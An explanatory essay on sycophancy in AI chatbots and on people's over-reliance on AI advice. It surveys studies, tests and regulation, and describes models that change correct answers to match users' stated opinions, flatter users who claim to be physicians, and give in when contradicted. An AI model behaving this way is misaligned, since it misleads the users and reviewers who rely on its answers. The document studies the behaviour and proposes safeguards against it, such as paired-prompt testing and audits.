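In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their decision first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, although people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

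Having users answer before they see the aid's advice assumes that the aid's answer does not depend on theirs. Suppose a radiologist rates each mammogram before she sees any advice, but her hospital's language model reads the whole patient file, including her rating. If the model repeats her rating and she thinks it worked independently, its agreement will make her overconfident.

The hospital therefore has to record her rating in a field that the model cannot read. The model receives only the images and the medical facts, and the software then shows her rating and the model's side by side. Where they differ, she goes back to the images. She should still pass on what she has observed, such as a lump she can feel, because observations are evidence, and withhold only her conclusion.

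This is harder to arrange with an ordinary chatbot. The man with the café can write down his decision and open a new conversation, but a stored profile or an earlier chat may still reveal what he hopes. A user's job title can also affect the answer. In tests on medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that the odds of a sycophantic answer in longer conversations were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople. At those odds, a model that gave in to 5% of laypeople would give in to about 12% of users who claimed to be physicians. A doctor checking her diagnosis would do better not to mention her profession, though she might then get a less technical answer.

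Users can decide before seeing the aid's answer and keep their view from the aid. Two tested findings support this safeguard. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, and models change their answers to fit stated opinions. None of these experiments tested both steps together. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded their participants' leanings but had no comparison group that kept its leaning private.

### Neutral questions

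Someone who can't hide an opinion completely can still phrase the question more neutrally. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions expressing the same idea, especially when the statements were in the first person. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the researchers tested 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-5, and turning statements into questions reduced agreement bias by 24%.

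The model can also do the rephrasing for the user. When Dubois and colleagues had the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it, sycophancy fell more than when they told the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) found that a plain instruction against sycophancy can even backfire, and that asking the model to consider the opposite assumption works better.

The wording of an opinion also affects sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions, expressing the user's opinion in 21 ways. Every model was susceptible. Opinions framed as shared with the model, such as "we think", had the strongest effect, and opinions attributed to another AI had the weakest. Brookings reports that some models are less sycophantic when users say they are unsure, and recommends teaching people to state how confident they are.

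A question can still reveal what answer the user hopes for. "Is my café a good idea?" is grammatically neutral, but few people ask it hoping for a no. The man might do better to send the figures and ask whether a café with this rent and these takings would cover its costs.

These studies measured what models wrote, so they don't show that people who ask neutrally make better decisions or trust the answers appropriately. Neutral phrasing also doesn't protect against ordinary errors, and a user who receives a more balanced answer may even have more reason to stop checking. It can't help the pilot, who doesn't ask a question to get a terrain warning.

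### Second opinions

A second aid is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a user holds a mistaken view on 100 questions and tells two chatbots, each of which agrees with her on 40. If their errors are unrelated, both will agree with her on only about 16, and at least one will contradict her on the other 84. If both agree with her on the same 40, the second chatbot never corrects a mistake that the first one missed.

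Two chatbots from different companies could easily share these errors, because both companies may have trained their models on the choices of similar raters, who find the same misconceptions convincing. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. *Why LLMs Give In* compared sycophancy across 500 medical questions and several models. In single exchanges, it varied much more between questions (67-fold) than between models (3.2-fold). Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories. A patient who gets a flattering answer about a risk factor from one chatbot may therefore get the same answer from the next.

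The study did not test pairs of models as second opinions, and a shared weakness could also come from similar training texts or from the questions. The user can still remove one shared cause by not telling both chatbots her opinion. A second opinion from the same model in a new, neutrally worded conversation may be more useful than one from a different model that has been given her view.

With aids built for accuracy, the aim is to check the aid's output against separate evidence, such as the radio navigation system that the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not use.

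### Paired prompts before release

A developer can run the changed-view test before release, using a large set of paired prompts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows how to separate flattery from ignorance. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in both their original and swapped order. They then added wrong opinions and used a strict count, in which a model failed a question if any of these opinions changed its answer. Because the model had already answered the question correctly in both orders, a change was unlikely to be a simple mistake.

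The result of a sycophancy test depends heavily on the conversation around the question. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) put the same opinions to a model in three settings. The model agreed 93% of the time in a casual chat with a friend, 5% of the time with a neutral prompt, and 2% of the time when asked for an expert's honest assessment. A company that tested only neutral prompts would have approved this model without seeing how often it agrees in casual chat. All three models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also gave in more often over several rounds than in one.

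A thorough test would vary the tone, the user's role, the strength of the opinion and the number of rounds. It would also vary the facts, to catch an aid that praises every plan.

Paired prompts, which differ only in the opinion the user states, are no use for testing a terrain warning system, because it has no input for the pilot's opinion. It needs tests against known terrain. A hospital program built for accuracy may still receive an opinion, such as a referral note that says "probably benign", so its developer should test it both with paired prompts and against cases with known diagnoses.

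### People who review AI output

Many organisations rely on a person to check an AI's work. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of such checking. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and most participants knew little about these subjects.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not reliably improve their overall score, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The chance of a £6 bonus had no detectable effect.

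In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They rated how likely each answer was, read a reply from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without the suggestions. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions with no AI also got 73% right.

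Researching the model's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants found support for some of the model's claims and so became more confident in its conclusion. All the participants had given their own view first, but this did not prevent the effect, perhaps because people who are nearly guessing have no firm judgement to defend.

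In the second study, GPT-4 wrote its replies before the participants saw the questions, so it could not have been flattering them. But when a reviewer can argue with the model, it may change its answer to agree with them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then sent a follow-up message. "Are you sure? Please reconsider" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. Telling the model it was wrong and giving the opposite answer changed 15.5% to 34%.

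On average, contradiction turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in about 6%. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of only 6.3, from 60.4% to 54.2%. Both figures show a drop, but its size is uncertain. The messages were also a simple imitation of an AI agent's working conditions, with no tools and no human reviewer.

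Still, the result suggests that a model backing down is weak evidence that the reviewer was right. Jittham points out that a real correction looks the same from the outside as giving in. A reviewer who suspects a mistake could ask for the evidence, or ask again in a new conversation without saying what she suspects. Her employer can also plant known errors in the output and count how many she finds, a method Ibrahim and colleagues recommend for measuring over-reliance. Some of the errors should match what the reviewer already believes, so that the test also covers flattery.

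### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the article applies, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

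Experiments on training and warnings suggest that awareness is one of the weaker remedies. The power to override an output is a stronger one, but it helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong. Article 14 does not mention that a system might adapt its output to the overseer's opinion, and it wouldn't normally cover a chatbot that advises someone about a café.

Article 5 of the Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban might cover a company that deliberately used flattery to exploit its customers. It fits less well when a model has learned to flatter from users' ratings without anyone intending it.

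In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards, including independent audits. The letter was a warning under existing laws and created no new rule. Brookings proposes that companies publish measurements of their systems' sycophancy, bias and uncertainty. Paired prompts could supply these measurements, and an outside auditor could repeat them without establishing what the company intended.
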